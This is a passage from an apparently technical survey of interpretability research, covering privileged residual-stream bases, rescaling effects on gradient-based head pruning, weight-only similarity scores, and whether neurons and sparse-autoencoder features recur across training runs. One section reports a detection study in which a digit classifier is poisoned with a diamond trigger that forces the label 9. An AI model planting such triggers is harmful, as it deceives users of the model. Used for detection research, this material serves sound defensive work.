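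Some coordinate directions in the residual stream of trained transformers are special. Earlier work had found that a few coordinates carry unusually large activations. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah, 2023) measured this effect using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the activations' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If no direction were special, a vector's coordinates should be roughly normally distributed. In trained transformers the kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to about 3.

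They then tested possible causes one at a time:

- **Normalization.** The learned scale factors treat each coordinate separately. A model without separate scale factors still had special coordinates.
- **Numerical precision.** Rounding errors depend on the coordinates, but training with higher precision did not remove the effect.
- **A need for special coordinates.** They put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. The model learned about as well, but its residual stream no longer had special coordinates.

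That left Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, as their suspected cause. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so it points along (1, 1), about 8 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the first step points exactly along it. Two equivalent networks can therefore stop being equivalent after one step of Adam, whereas plain gradient descent would take the same step in both coordinate systems.

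This shows that Adam can distinguish the coordinate axes, but not why it would make a few coordinates so large. Elhage and colleagues reached their explanation by elimination and called it provisional. Morrow's experiments on a small language model fit the idea that the optimizer matters, though they concern queries and keys, not the residual stream. The difference between W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ stayed constant with plain stochastic gradient descent but not with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Resetting the weights to a balanced version every 200 steps did not change AdamW's loss, so the weights it had drifted to were not needed for good performance.

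A special coordinate is thus a real property of a trained model, and it matters for tasks such as storing the model at low precision. But it is not evidence about the function, because a rotation can remove it without changing any output. It may also differ between training runs. If two runs used the same special directions in a different order, reordering the residual stream should align them well, but in Theus and colleagues' experiments, reordering left a barrier that rotation removed. The residual stream seems to resemble the ReLU layers that Brown and colleagues studied, whose neuron axes were privileged but not shared.

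### Breaking the rotation symmetry on purpose

A designer can give one direction a fixed role instead of accepting arbitrary coordinates. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) add untrained biases to the queries and values of each head. They draw the biases at random for each training batch and use only their average at inference. The average query bias b is 0.5 in every coordinate.

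The biases must not be trainable, because a trainable bias could rotate with the weights and restore the symmetry. They must also vary between batches, because a single fixed direction would still allow every rotation that leaves that direction unchanged.

The query bias b adds k·b (apart from the usual scaling) to the score of every key k, which multiplies the key's attention weight by the exponential of that amount before normalization. A head can therefore learn to strengthen a class of tokens by pointing their keys along b, or to weaken it by pointing them the opposite way. The angle between a key and b has a fixed effect on attention, whereas in an ordinary head the angle to this direction would be arbitrary, because a rotation could change it without changing the head's output.

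Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and measured how closely the key of each token in the vocabulary lined up with b. The highest cosine similarities, averaged over all heads, came to 0.49 in ordinary models, about what random directions would give, and 0.73 in the modified models. In one head of the first layer, the tokens most closely aligned with b included "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", while word fragments such as "oll" and "arn" pointed the other way. All 12 modified models in the main analysis strengthened words that start sentences, and 11 weakened noise such as encoding errors.

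These measurements use the keys of isolated tokens, which are close to what a head in the first layer receives. Later heads receive a residual stream that already includes the outputs of earlier layers, so the fixed direction may be less informative there. Silverstein and colleagues leave this for future work.

The effect on performance depended on the optimizer. With Energy Conserving Descent, a method based on the physics of frictionless motion, the best validation loss fell from 3.93 to 3.35. Silverstein and colleagues explain that the rotation symmetry traps some of this optimizer's motion in directions that do not affect the loss. With AdamW, which already treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, the loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. Each figure is the best of two runs, and the gain for Energy Conserving Descent shrank to 0.03 when the feedforward layers used GELU. Accuracy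 on a set of logic puzzles rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Giving a direction a fixed meaning may therefore somewhat worsen the performance of models trained with AdamW.

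## Importance scores and comparisons computed from weights

Rescaling a head's queries and keys by inverse factors leaves its attention scores unchanged, but it can change how important the head appears. A common measure of importance is the size of the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. Engineers use gradients to decide which heads to prune, or delete to make the model smaller. Kim shows that the size of these gradients depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights a network uses, and that pruning two equivalent versions of a network by the same rule can give very different models.

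### How rescaling changes the gradients

Suppose the loss depends only on the product of a query weight q = 2 and a key weight k = 3, and rises at a rate of 1 as the product grows. The gradient of the loss with respect to q is then k, which is 3, and the gradient with respect to k is q, which is 2. If we double q and halve k, the product is still 6, but the gradients are now 1.5 and 4.

The same happens with whole matrices. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Let a be the sum of the squared key gradients before the change, and b the sum of the squared query gradients. The head's joint score S, the length of the two gradients taken together, is then given by

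S² = ac² + b/c².

In the example, a = 4 and b = 9, so S² rises from 13 to 18.25.

Suppose head 1 has a = b = 1 and head 2 has a = b = √2. Their squared scores are 2 and 4, so head 2 ranks higher. Rescaling head 1 with c = 2 raises its squared score to 4 + ¼ = 4.25, which puts it above head 2. Each head still attends to the same tokens and produces the same output as before.

Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads. A head's squared score can't fall below 2√(ab), but it has no upper limit because ac² keeps growing with c. One can therefore choose target scores that put the heads in any order, as long as every target is above every head's minimum, and solve for each head's c. The theorem requires that no gradient is zero and that each head can be rescaled independently. If several heads share keys, it applies to groups of heads.

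The factors need not be extreme. In one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads without changing any prediction.

### Pruning equivalent models

Kim also measured how much rankings change under scale factors that were not chosen to produce a particular order. In each of 66 audits, Kim rescaled either the queries and keys or the values and outputs of one attention layer in a language classifier, using factors between 0.125 and 10. In the median audit, only one of the three highest-ranked heads was still in the top three after rescaling. Two random choices of three heads out of 12 would share 0.75 heads on average, so the agreement was close to chance. Rankings changed less when the factors were closer to 1. In a separate series on DistilBERT, the average overlap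 between the top three was 79% for factors between 0.5 and 2, and 51% for factors between 0.125 and 10.

Of the language classifiers, ELECTRA, another model trained on the film reviews, showed the largest effect on accuracy. Its accuracy before pruning was 95.18%. Kim ranked all 144 heads by their gradients and deleted the lowest 22, once using the original weights and once using a rescaled version. Eighteen of the 22 deleted heads were the same both times. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, about the same as guessing, with the original weights, but only to 94.84% with the rescaled ones. Pruning with the original weights removed every head in the final layer, while pruning with the rescaled weights kept two of them.

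The original weights gave the worse result here, so rescaling is not harmful in itself. Pruning different heads can also lead to similar accuracy. When Kim pruned RoBERTa, a similar model, on the same task, the choices of heads differed but the accuracies stayed within one percentage point of each other. So similar accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that two rankings identify the same heads as important.

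The same problem affects training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much each example can change the model. These methods shrink any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold. In the median audit, rescaling the weights moved 20.8% of the examples across the threshold, although the model's output for every example stayed the same.

### Scores that survive rescaling

Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem because they depend only on the network's function. They measure, for example, how the loss changes when a pixel changes. Kim confirmed this with an image model, where rescaling left the input gradients almost identical (the cosine similarity was at least 0.99998 for every image). The theorem is therefore not an objection to methods that use input gradients to find which parts of an image influenced a prediction.

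One remedy for scores of internal components is to balance each head before computing the gradients, by rescaling its query and key weights to the same overall size. If these sizes are 8 and 2, halving the query weights and doubling the key weights makes both 4. If someone has already rescaled the head to 16 and 1, dividing the query weights by 4 and multiplying the key weights by 4 gives the same result.

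Another remedy is to multiply the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, which Kim calls a path-normalized score. In the example with q = 2 and k = 3, the squared score is (2 × 3)² + (3 × 2)² = 72. Doubling q and halving k leaves it at (4 × 1.5)² + (1.5 × 4)² = 72. Some established pruning methods multiply each weight by its own gradient, so this rescaling doesn't change their scores either. Kim's results are therefore evidence against using the raw length of a gradient to measure importance, but not against all pruning methods that use gradients.

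Rescaling also leaves ablation scores unchanged. Ablation needs no gradients, but it takes a separate pass through the data for every head. In all 66 audits, each of the three remedies selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling. But the remedies work only for the symmetries they were designed to handle. For example, splitting a head in two would still change the effect of removing it.

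LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds a product BA to it, where B has r columns and A has r rows. Some methods save parameters by deleting the least important of the r column-row pairs. However, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Because G can mix the pairs as well as rescale them, their importance scores need more than a correction for rescaling.

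Suppose r = 2 and BA is the identity matrix. In one version, the first pair contributes the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the second contributes the rest. In an equivalent version, the first pair contributes the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 0), and the second contributes the matrix with rows (0, −10) and (0, 1). Deleting the first pair changes the product by a matrix of size 1 in the first version and about 10 in the second. Kim proves that this change can be arbitrarily large, so what the adapter computes does not determine how important the first pair is.

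Kim's quotient score is invariant under all these changes. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA. The score is

‖Π_B Z + ZΠ_A − Π_B ZΠ_A‖,

where Π_B projects onto the space spanned by the columns of B, and Π_A onto the space spanned by the rows of A. The formula keeps the part of Z that corresponds to possible small changes of the product while its rank stays r. Multiplying B by G gives different columns that span the same space, so Π_B does not change, and neither does Π_A. One can compute the score from the ordinary gradients of A and B. But it gives only one number for the whole adapter and does not rank the r pairs, because the function does not determine what the individual pairs are.

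An invariant score need not be useful. For example, a score of 1 for every head would be invariant. In one experiment, Kim pruned a RoBERTa model that detects paraphrases, removing the seven lowest-ranked heads in each of four rounds. With raw gradients, the pruned model's accuracy was 89.22% using the original weights and 89.95% using the rescaled ones. Balancing produced the same choices from both versions, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 88.24%. Balancing is also only a convention. Making every head's query weights twice as large as its key weights would be just as consistent and could give a different ranking.

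### Whether models are rescaled in practice

Kim argues that the theorem matters even for models that nobody has deliberately rescaled, because compression software changes weights in this way. For example, it may even out their ranges, and SliceGPT rotates the residual stream before deleting some of its dimensions. If an engineer then prunes the model using raw gradients, which heads are removed can depend on an earlier step that was not meant to affect that choice. However, the audits use scale factors that Kim chose, so they do not measure how often this happens in real compression pipelines.

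Kim also found that public models are already slightly unbalanced. In eight trained models, the sizes of a head's query and key weights typically differed by about 2%, and never by more than 19%. Value and output weights typically differed by about 9%, and by at most 43%. Balancing these models would require factors between 0.837 and 1.077, which are much closer to 1 than the factors in the main audits or even the mild range from 0.5 to 2.

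Even mild rescaling can change the accuracy of a pruned model. When Kim rescaled the values and outputs of the paraphrase model by factors from 0.5 to 2, the two pruned models differed in accuracy by 17.89 percentage points. But the much smaller imbalance from training may have little effect. In another experiment on this model, Kim repeatedly removed the highest-ranked heads, and the final accuracy was 68.63% with both the original and the balanced weights, compared with 82.11% with the strongly rescaled weights.

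Raw gradients may therefore be a reasonable rule of thumb for newly trained models, because training usually leaves the weights nearly balanced. But their success would depend on training, and the ranking would still not be a property of the function.

### Predicting what a head does from its weights

Gradients and ablations require data. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives a measure of attention heads from their weights alone. It applies to models with rotary position encoding, where the score between two tokens depends on the matrix

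G(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K,

with Δ as the distance between them and R(Δ) as the rotation for that distance. The changes to queries and keys that rotary encoding still allows leave G(Δ) the same at every distance. Bento's measure ρ is the average of

‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can process. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The measure compares the part of the scores that changes with distance to the part that does not.

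For a head with a single rotating plane and identity matrices for W_Q and W_K, the ratio ρ is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle of rotation. It is 0 for no rotation, 2 for 90 degrees and 4 for 180 degrees. A head that relies on slowly rotating planes therefore has a low ρ. If ρ is 0, distance has no effect on the head's scores at any of the sampled distances, whatever the input.

Bento tested whether ρ predicts which heads are induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of "B". Because this depends on matching content, Bento expected induction heads to have a low ρ. Bento gave the models repeated random sequences and scored how strongly each head showed the induction pattern. The table gives the Spearman correlation (a comparison of rank orders that ranges from −1 to 1) between this score and ρ.

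| Model | Parameters | Correlation with ρ | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are consistent, but a low ρ is not enough to identify an induction head, because the lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is about 300 heads. Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity, not use. A head with a high ρ can respond to position but may not do so on a given input.

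Bento also used ρ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that adapts rotary encoding to longer texts. Applying YaRN only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ did less damage on short texts than applying it to all of them. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.63 to 12.92 with half the heads modified and to 19.37 with all of them. This is weak evidence for ρ, because modifying any half of the heads might do less damage than modifying all of them, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half.

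The measure covers only queries and keys, and Bento tested it only in models without biases. Some changes to the weights also alter ρ without changing the function. For example, a change to G that adds the same number to all of a position's scores has no effect on attention, but it can alter ρ. Bento argues that weight decay discourages components of G that have no effect. Absorbing the normalization scale factors into W_Q and W_K also preserves the function but generally changes ρ, so researchers who compare models by ρ need to treat these factors the same way in each model.

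### Comparing whole networks by their weights

Similarity scores based on activations can differ between networks that compute the same function, and they depend on the chosen inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a score that avoids both problems, but only for networks that multiply numbers where ordinary networks use activation functions. The basic component is a bilinear layer,

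f(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx),

where D, L and R are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every output of such a layer is a polynomial in the inputs, and one can collect its coefficients in a table called a tensor.

Two layers that compute the same function can have different tensors, so the tensors need to be symmetrized before they are compared. Take a layer with one hidden neuron that computes x₁x₂. If L reads x₁ and R reads x₂, the table of coefficients has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Swapping L and R gives the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The function is the same, but the cosine similarity between the tables is 0. Symmetrization averages each table with its transpose, which gives the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0) in both cases, so the similarity becomes 1. Two layers have the same symmetrized tensor exactly when they compute the same polynomial.

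Tensor similarity is a cosine similarity between symmetrized tensors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that it equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. They also weight the entries so that the score reflects how similar the outputs are on average for normally distributed inputs. This weighting affects only scores below 1. For example, x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of 0 without it and ⅓ with it.

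The main test was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer model to read digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training it after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The model answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its test accuracy on ordinary images remained at 81%.

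The experiment compared versions of the model saved before and after the backdoor training to see which scores reflected the change. The table shows the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them. A larger difference means the score separates the groups more clearly.

| Score | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
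| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the trigger worked best, but this requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needed no images, and restricting it to one output showed which digit was involved. But it did not identify the trigger or show whether the change was malicious, and the test required clean versions of the same model for comparison.

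Tensor similarity can also track how a network changes during training. In one experiment, a one-layer model learning to add numbers modulo 113 first memorized the training examples and only later began to solve new ones, a delayed jump known as grokking. Tensor similarity showed that the model's function kept changing after its accuracy on new examples had reached 100%. In a small language model with two attention layers, tensor similarity separated distinct stages of training, while the other scores mainly distinguished the earliest versions of the model from the rest.

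For deeper networks, the full tensor is too large to compute, so the algorithm symmetrizes each layer separately. As a result, a low score doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions. For example, the first layer of one network might compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, while the first layer of another computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. If the second layer of each multiplies the two results, both networks compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the algorithm gives them a similarity of 0.

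The score also counts differences on inputs that never occur in practice. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the models' actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of these, but fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. The fourth number was then almost never the right answer, so many weights had no effect on the models' answers but still counted towards tensor similarity. Sensitivity to such weights helps when looking for a backdoor, but it can make two models look different even if they behave alike on all realistic inputs.

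The main limitation of tensor similarity is that it cannot compare most current language models, because they use activation functions that are not polynomials, such as softmax. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multiplicative networks can perform about as well as standard ones, and argue that these networks are useful for testing interpretability methods even if developers never adopt them widely.

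## Whether separate training runs learn the same neurons and features

To learn which parts of a network recur in another training run, which a similarity score for a whole layer or network does not show, researchers match individual neurons, usually by the correlation between their activations on the same inputs. Reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change these correlations, so neither can explain a failed match.

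### Matching neurons in image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, each starting from different random weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Many channels had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network, but others had none. The table shows the share of channels in one network that had no partner in a second network with a correlation above 0.5.

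| Convolutional layer | Channels without a partner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Li and colleagues matched channels in two ways. One gave every channel a different partner, as activation matching in Git Re-Basin does, and the other let several channels share a partner. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. This may be because one network uses six channels for faces and the other uses five, so the sixth has to take an unrelated partner.

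They then predicted each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, the predictions used an average of 2.5 channels and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. In the first layer, they used an average of 4.7 channels and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. Small groups of channels in the two networks therefore carried much of the same information, but along different directions.

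In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty. These layers may have learned different features, but the fitting may also have failed. In the third layer, a mild penalty lowered the error from 0.434 to 0.383, although the map without a penalty could have used the same weights.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they used 100 million tokens of text to find its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. Because a model has tens of thousands of neurons, the best match can correlate fairly well by chance. They therefore subtracted the highest correlation found after applying a random, approximate rotation to the neurons within each layer. The average difference over the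 four models is the neuron's excess correlation.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, meaning its best correlation minus the baseline, was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in the smallest GPT-2.

The figures show that very few neurons in these language models have a close counterpart in every run. They do not show that language models are less consistent than image classifiers, because the subtraction makes the cutoff of 0.5 stricter than the 0.5 in the AlexNet experiment. The cutoff is also arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges.

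Neurons that recur across training runs, called universal neurons, are usually easy to interpret. They are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most to that letter and also to words beginning with it. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, or to medical writing.

Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the universal neurons in later layers raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. They also found neurons with less obvious roles. Fixing one at higher activations made the model less certain of its predictions while barely changing how it ranked the possible next tokens. Another made an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which nearly switches the head off. Deleting that neuron's contribution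 to the head's input reduced this attention.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons, those that recur across separate training runs, through training. More than 80% remained universal at later stages, and ablating them significantly increased the loss. But the method can compare only 1% to 5% of a model's neurons across runs, so it leaves most of the model unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most behaviours.

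### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find units that are easier to interpret than neurons. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector x from a trained model and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. An SAE usually has many more features than x has dimensions. Training minimizes the average of

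‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second favours solutions in which few features are active at once. TopK SAEs replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations.

Like any network with a hidden layer, an SAE has a permutation symmetry, so the numbering of its features is arbitrary. The usual training method removes the scaling symmetry by giving every decoder direction a length of 1.

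Even apart from the order, the best solution need not be unique. Suppose the activations are three-dimensional and spread evenly in all directions. One SAE has six features, which point both ways along the three coordinate axes. It reconstructs every vector exactly. A second SAE has features that point both ways along

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

These directions are also perpendicular to each other, so the second SAE reconstructs every vector exactly, with the same average penalty. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature of the first SAE and any feature of the second is only ⅔.

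### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens with real models. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

They found the best one-to-one matching twice, once by the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors and once by that of the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

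The share of features the SAEs had in common fell when Paulo and Belrose gave them more features or let more features be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs. Comparing more runs reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the others.

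Some of these unshared features had good explanations, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A clear interpretation is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature, and a single SAE can miss features as interpretable as those it contains. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

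### Measuring and raising consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can achieve much higher consistency and should report it routinely. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched decoder directions:

PW-MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|,

where aᵢ and a′ⱼ are the feature directions of the two SAEs and π is a one-to-one matching of the n features.

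They argue that sparse data can make the solution unique. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the activations lie only along the coordinate axes. For the input (1, 0, 0), the first SAE's features have a total activation of 1 and the second's have ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅔ = 5⁄3, so the sparsity penalty is now lower for the first.

Song and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work to give exact conditions. Every activation vector must be a combination of at most k features, with no reconstruction error, and no two different combinations of k features may produce the same vector. If the data also contain a suitable collection of combinations, any two solutions are the same up to order and scale. The proof uses

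k·C(n, k)²

combinations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. This is 940,800 for 16 features with three active, and more than 10³⁶² for 16,384 features with 64 active. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 features and only 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97.

Real SAEs do not meet the first condition because their reconstructions are imperfect. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs learn directions that satisfy such conditions. The theorem therefore explains why consistency is possible but does not guarantee it for language models.

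On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a consistency score of about 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest score, so SAEs trained with other settings may be less consistent. Consistency also depended on how often a feature was active. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent.

The 0.80 is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of features above a similarity threshold. If seven of ten pairs have a similarity of 0.98 and the other three have 0.38, the average is 0.80, but 30% of the features have no good match.

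The two papers disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues found higher scores for TopK than for ReLU. They note that their ReLU SAEs had more features that were almost never active, which lowered the average.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) found the opposite order on GPT-2. They estimated how often each feature reappears in SAEs trained from other seeds, using 96 seeds in their main experiment. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did.

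| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. The ReLU SAE was more stable than the first TopK SAE at a similar reconstruction quality, but it needed almost three times as many active features. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features in TopK SAEs were still unstable.

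The number of active features can matter even more in a smaller model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m from three seeds and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs. With k features active at a time, the stable share was 64% for k = 64 and 56% for k = 128, but 3.4% for k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, though even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

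Making a dictionary much larger does not necessarily add many reproducible features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Only 22,000 features were stable in million-feature transcoders for a layer of Gemma 3 4B. In most configurations tested, more than half of shared features corresponded to single neurons of the original layer.

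Gerasimov and colleagues raised consistency by pooling features from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, an SAE built from these features explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires training several SAEs first. Lim and colleagues identify stable features with less compute by predicting stability from six measurements of a single SAE. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, their method ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

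### Three reasons why a match can fail

Neurons or features from two training runs may fail to match because the matching method missed the correspondence, because the networks represent the same subspace with different directions, or because the networks compute different things.

The choice of matching algorithm seems to matter little for SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared a rule that lets features share a partner with a one-to-one rule, and the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. However, both rules match each feature to a single partner. Suppose one SAE has a feature for numbers, while another has one for odd numbers and one for even numbers. Neither of those two is a full counterpart to the numbers feature, although together they do the same job.

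*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by letting one feature divide its weight among several partners. If a feature's activation splits equally between two features, each has an activation similarity of √½, or about 0.71, with the original. If it splits equally among four, the similarity falls to 0.5. A feature can therefore match a group well even when its best single partner scores low.

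The matching method can also produce false matches. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Comparing activations as well as directions detects such pairs. When Lim and colleagues made this comparison for stable features, the matched pairs had a median activation correlation of 0.90 at k = 64 and k = 128. The second-best matches had a median of at most 0.03, so the matches were not accidental.

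A stricter test compares how two features affect the model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) removed a feature from a layer of an image model, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

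Li also gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the feature is removed:

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ that of their activations, and r the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. At c = 0.7, this error cannot fall below 0.51, even if the features are active on exactly the same inputs. A pair that just passes the usual matching threshold of 0.7 can therefore add quite different vectors to the layer.

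Researchers can test whether unmatched features describe a common subspace by comparing groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE and found that those directions accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as for those of the first. They also made a synthetic dataset with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a two-dimensional plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

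The synthetic result shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause the instability. The GPT-2 evidence is less specific, because the model's unstable features span the equivalent of about 60% of the dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture much of any given direction.

Differences in computation cannot explain these SAE mismatches, because both SAEs describe the same model. Such differences are possible only between models from separate training runs, as in the AlexNet and GPT-2 experiments. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies of small models that found several algorithms for the same task, and the two families of XOR networks described earlier compute different functions. Comparing outputs on inputs outside the task can reveal such a difference in function.

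If the outputs agree, a linear map between the layers can help distinguish the remaining possibilities. A map that accurately predicts one network's activations from the other's on new inputs shows that both contain the information, even if no neurons match. The small loss from full linear stitching in Godfrey and colleagues' networks also suggests shared information. But a poor prediction does not prove that the networks compute different things, as the fitting problems in the AlexNet experiment illustrate. Showing that both networks use the information in the same way requires an intervention such as Li's, even when the map predicts well.

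The SAE results also provide a baseline for comparing models. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model shared only 42% of their features, so a 40% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models would not by itself show that the models differ. Researchers have to measure how much SAEs trained on the same model differ, for each model, before attributing a mismatch to the models.

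## Several circuits for one behaviour

Two SAEs trained on the same model can divide its activations into different features. Similarly, several different circuits in one network can each seem to explain the same behaviour. Parameter symmetries do not cause this, since the circuits all come from one fixed set of weights. Reordering or rescaling the neurons changes every candidate circuit along with them, so two different circuits remain different.

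In the network with a duplicated neuron, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x), either copy of that neuron produces a positive output by itself when x is above 1, so two circuits with no neuron in common can each explain why the output is positive. But a circuit that has to reproduce the exact output must contain both copies. The number of valid circuits therefore depends on what a circuit has to reproduce, as well as on the network.

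### Two strategies and their criteria

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability leave only one explanation. It defines an explanation as an algorithm together with its location in the network, and distinguishes two strategies for finding one.

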